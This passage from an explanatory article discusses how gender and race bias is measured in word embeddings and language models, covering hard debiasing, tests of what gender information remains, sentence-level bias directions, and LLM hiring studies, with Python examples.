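An association may still be harmful even if it is only weakly linked to performance. The 2020 study used classification tasks, which can show whether a program works worse for one group. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge that programs that generate text would be a better test of representational harm, such as a demeaning portrayal of a group. Some products also show the associations directly to users. If a writing tool suggests words by listing nearest neighbours, a user who types *woman* sees that list, with no later step to weaken the associations.

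The result also has little bearing on historical research. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT a good way to describe bias in human texts. A historian who ranks adjectives in novels from the 1910s is making a claim about the novels, which doesn't depend on how a hate speech filter performs.

### Removing the gender direction

Debiasing was meant to make embeddings safer, but it also tests whether the difference score captures all the gender information in a word's vector. If it does, other methods should find no gender information once the score is set to zero.

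The hard debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues has two steps. The first subtracts from every neutral word the part of its vector that lies along the gender direction *g*, then scales the result back to length 1:

*w*′ = [*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*] / |*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*|

In the invented example, *g* is the first axis and *nurse* is (0.36, 0.48, 0.48, 0.64). Setting the first number to zero leaves a vector of length 0.93, and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0, 0.51, 0.51, 0.69). The cosines with *she* and *he* change from 0.56 and 0.36 to 0.49 for both.

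The second step adjusts pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that they differ only along *g*. A neutral word such as *babysit* is then equally close to both. A drawback is that *grandfather* loses its separate meaning as a verb.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then generated analogies for *she* and *he* again and showed the top 150 to crowd workers. The share that a majority of them judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The vectors did about as well as before on standard tests, and accuracy on one set of analogies stayed at 57.0%.

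The fall to 6% is weaker evidence of successful debiasing than it seems, because the analogy generator scores pairs along the direction that debiasing removes. After debiasing, the difference between two neutral words has no component along that direction, so the score is exactly zero. The generator therefore could not have returned pairs such as *nurse* and *surgeon*, whatever else the vectors contained. A fair test has to measure gender associations without relying on that direction.

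### What remains after debiasing

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) ran such tests on two kinds of debiased vectors. They used the hard-debiased Google News embedding and a version of GloVe that other researchers had trained to put most gender information into the last number of each vector, so that a user could delete it.

First they took the 500 most female and 500 most male words in the original vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. A clustering program divided the debiased vectors of these words into two groups without using the original scores. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly skewed words and used it to predict whether another 4,000 had originally skewed male or female. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tests. Finally, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally skewed male, and correlated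 that count with the word's own original score.

| Test | Google News, original | Google News, debiased | GloVe, ordinary | GloVe, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the expected cluster | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Words classified correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

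WEAT also still found that female names were closer to family words and male names to career words.

Removing the gender direction hardly changes the similarity between two neutral words. Suppose *nurse* and *receptionist* have a cosine of 0.50 with each other and both score 0.33 on the gender direction. After debiasing, their cosine is (0.50 − 0.33²)/(1 − 0.33²), or 0.44. For two occupations that both score 0.08, which is more typical, the cosine falls only from 0.500 to 0.497. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist* and *caregiver*.

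A difference score of zero therefore does not show that the gender information is gone. The vector still has 299 other dimensions, and a program can learn from them which words used to lean female. Gonen and Goldberg worry about a résumé classifier that is never given *she* or *he* but learns to give higher scores to words that men use more often.

Their figures do not measure how much prejudice remains, because part of the clustering reflects topic. The most skewed words included *bra* and *breastfeeding* on one side and *training camp* and *rookie* on the other, and any useful embedding has to separate clothing and childcare from sport. The words were also the extremes of a vocabulary of 26,189, and ordinary words would be harder to classify. Still, the tests refute the claim that debiasing makes the vectors gender-neutral.

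This code continues the earlier program and repeats the clustering test. A real study needs a much longer list of gendered words to exclude.

```python
from sklearn.cluster import KMeans

N = M - np.outer(M @ d, d)                    # remove the she-he direction
N = N / np.linalg.norm(N, axis=1, keepdims=True)

specific = {"she", "he", "her", "his", "him", "herself", "himself",
            "woman", "man", "women", "men", "mother", "father"}
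ranked = [i for i in np.argsort(scores) if words[i] not in specific]
extreme = ranked[:500] + ranked[-500:]
side = np.array([0] * 500 + [1] * 500)        # 0 = he end, 1 = she end

for name, X in [("before", M), ("after", N)]:
    c = KMeans(n_clusters=2, n_init=10, random_state=0).fit_predict(X[extreme])
    match = (c == side).mean()
    print(name, max(match, 1 - match))
```

A more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, removes many directions. As *Is She Even Relevant?* explains, it trains a classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats with new classifiers. This removes information that a straight boundary can separate, but a classifier with curved boundaries, like the one Gonen and Goldberg used, might still find more.

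The same problem affects whole documents. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used 24,000 synthetic job applications, each with a short biography. With the original biographies, a classifier predicted the applicant's gender with at least 96.9% accuracy for all nine embedding models. With names, pronouns and titles removed, accuracy was still between 74.5% and 80.2%. The static embeddings, fastText and GloVe, scored 74.5% and 75.7%, and OpenAI's larger embedding model scored highest. The embeddings therefore still contain clues to gender, which a hiring program may or may not use.

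### Difference vectors from sentences

A contextual model such as BERT gives a word a different vector in each sentence and at each layer, so it has no single vector for *nurse* to rank and no single vectors for *she* and *he* to subtract.

One solution is to give the model each word on its own. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) scores words this way in 12 language models, using the average of the difference vectors of five word pairs. It expresses each score in standard deviations within a vocabulary of 39,953 words, so that a model with widely spread scores does not dominate the average across models.

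The more common solution is to subtract averages over many sentences:

1. Write or collect two sets of sentences that differ in gender, such as sentences about *she* and sentences about *he*.
2. Run them through the model and record the vectors at one layer, either for a chosen word or averaged over the sentence.
3. Average the vectors in each set, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Score a new sentence by its dot product with the result, scaled to length 1.

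This code does it for BERT with four short templates:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoTokenizer, AutoModel

tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased")
bert = AutoModel.from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased")

def sentence_vector(text, layer=8):
    with torch.no_grad():
        out = bert(**tok(text, return_tensors="pt"), output_hidden_states=True)
    return out.hidden_states[layer][0].mean(dim=0).numpy()

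templates = ["{} is here.", "{} arrived late.",
             "{} likes music.", "I think {} is right."]
f = np.mean([sentence_vector(t.format("she")) for t in templates], axis=0)
m = np.mean([sentence_vector(t.format("he")) for t in templates], axis=0)
axis = (f - m) / np.linalg.norm(f - m)

for job in ["nurse", "plumber", "teacher"]:
    v = sentence_vector(f"The {job} is here.")
    print(job, (v - (f + m) / 2) @ axis)
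```

The layer and the templates are choices that a static embedding does not require, and a careful study repeats the test with other layers and templates. The scores are more useful for comparing occupations than for deciding whether one is "female", because sentences about *the nurse* differ from sentences about *she* in more than gender.

*Is She Even Relevant?* trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch and found a gender direction with a classifier instead of averages. It then placed occupations in short sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber"). Proper use of the context would move the vector for *plumber* towards the female side, but the trained model often failed to do this. Its vectors matched the stated gender much more accurately when the sentence fitted the stereotype. A contextual model can therefore keep an association that the sentence contradicts. However,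 the scores measure the model's internal vectors, and a program built on them could still get the plumber's gender right from the word *zij*.

### Text-embedding models in search and hiring

Many search and recruitment systems use text-embedding models, which represent a whole query, job advertisement or résumé as one vector. These systems rank documents largely by the cosine similarity between each document's vector and the query's, so the vectors affect the output much more directly than in a hate speech filter.

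*Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) applies a version of WEAT for sentences to models designed for the job market and finds significant associations between gender and occupation, but it does not test whether these associations affect recommendations. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* comes closer to testing this, because it examines the ranked lists a user would see and finds that they change with the gender of the job title in the query.

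Raw cosines between documents can be misleading. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) compared six models using 99,000 real biographies from 28 professions. Yadav measured the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within each profession, counting a lower cosine as more bias. The average fell from 0.776 in one model to 0.599 after knowledge distillation, which trains a model to copy another model's output. The paper's summary describes this as a significant increase in measured bias.

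But a model that spreads all biographies further apart will lower the cosine even if it treats women and men alike. When Yadav subtracted the average vector or removed the strongest shared directions, the difference became unstable and sometimes changed sign, so Yadav does not treat the fall in cosine as conclusive by itself. A second test, which compared stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, gave some evidence of increased bias, but only in certain categories.

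The same paper describes a statistical error in an early version of its analysis, which treated every pair of biographies as separate evidence, up to 290 million pairs for one profession. This gave a difference of 0.0046 between two models a p-value of almost zero. Each biography appeared in thousands of pairs, so there was far less independent evidence than there were pairs. Yadav replaced this analysis with a comparison across the 28 professions.

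A better experiment changes the name on a résumé and checks whether the résumé's position in the results changes. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) adds a necessary control by also swapping names within a group, such as one white woman's name for another's, and it matches the names by frequency. If these swaps move the résumé as far as swaps between groups do, the system is sensitive to names in general, and the movement is not evidence of racial or gender bias.

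### Large language models

Static embeddings are poor predictors of how large language models treat job applicants. In the tests by Caliskan and colleagues, African American names were less strongly associated with pleasant words, which suggests that a hiring system would favour white applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models on pairs of applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. An OpenAI model from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and by 2026 there was no detectable gap. The direction of the bias changed within three years, so an association measured in old news articles could not have predicted it.

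Later training is one possible reason. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted four successive versions of the model OLMo 3 to write about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the person's gender. Each later training stage made female characters more likely, and the odds of a female character were 3.14 times as high in the last version as in the first. Except in heavily male occupations, women made up a larger share of the characters than of American workers.

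Yet in the text used for the first of these later stages, most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men, so anyone counting associations in that text would have predicted the wrong direction. Gadhia and colleagues also report that the first version's occupational stereotypes persisted. Training seems to have moved most occupations towards women but kept much of their order, and a comparison of ranks alone would miss that shift.

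Experiments that alter the internal vectors provide stronger evidence about cause. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first tested models on résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. The models showed little bias when given simple instructions and a warning against discrimination. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, and the models consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

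The researchers then computed race and gender directions in the open models by subtracting group averages, using a separate set of synthetic scenarios. For each internal vector *v* and direction *u* of length 1, they calculated

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores on *u*. If the averages are 1 and 3, every vector gets a score of 2. With *b* = 0, this is the subtraction in hard debiasing. They applied it to every word and layer, and the gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5% in all cases and usually below 1%.

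The method also worked when the only indication of race in the résumé was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the four models, but by 3.7 points for one of the others.

This shows that the directions affected decisions, which no ranking of static vectors can show. Karvonen and Marks measured whether the models still used race and gender when choosing applicants. Their finding is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's result, because a separate classifier might still recover both from the altered vectors.

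An internal difference does not always reach the output. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built an "expertise" direction in three small models from 2024 by subtracting the average vector for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from the average for sentences by self-described experts. They then gave the models 111 résumés for a job in information technology, changing the names to signal race and gender. Adding or subtracting the expertise vector changed the share of applicants the models would hire:

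| Model | Expertise subtracted | Unchanged | Expertise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Without this intervention, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, although the researchers report that the internal scores did. They conclude that tests of behaviour can miss bias that might appear in other circumstances.

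The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. In a related experiment with users' questions, Fuentes and Mueller describe internal differences by race and gender in the paper's text, but write beneath the chart of these results that the differences were not significant. Differences by income were clearer and also appeared in the complexity of the models' answers. In Llama-3-8B, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the direction may not represent expertise in that model's hiring decisions.

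*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* compares associations with decisions in eight newer models, using Chilean surnames that signal social class. It measures the associations from probabilities the models were asked to assign, rather than from their vectors. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned elite surnames a probability of high status 62 percentage points higher than it assigned common ones, yet its decisions about otherwise identical applicants were practically the same. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63).

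With only eight models, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decisions themselves are better evidence. In five of the eight models, including Gemini, the effect of an elite surname was small enough to pass a test for practical equivalence, for which the study had set a limit in advance of a tenth of a standard deviation.
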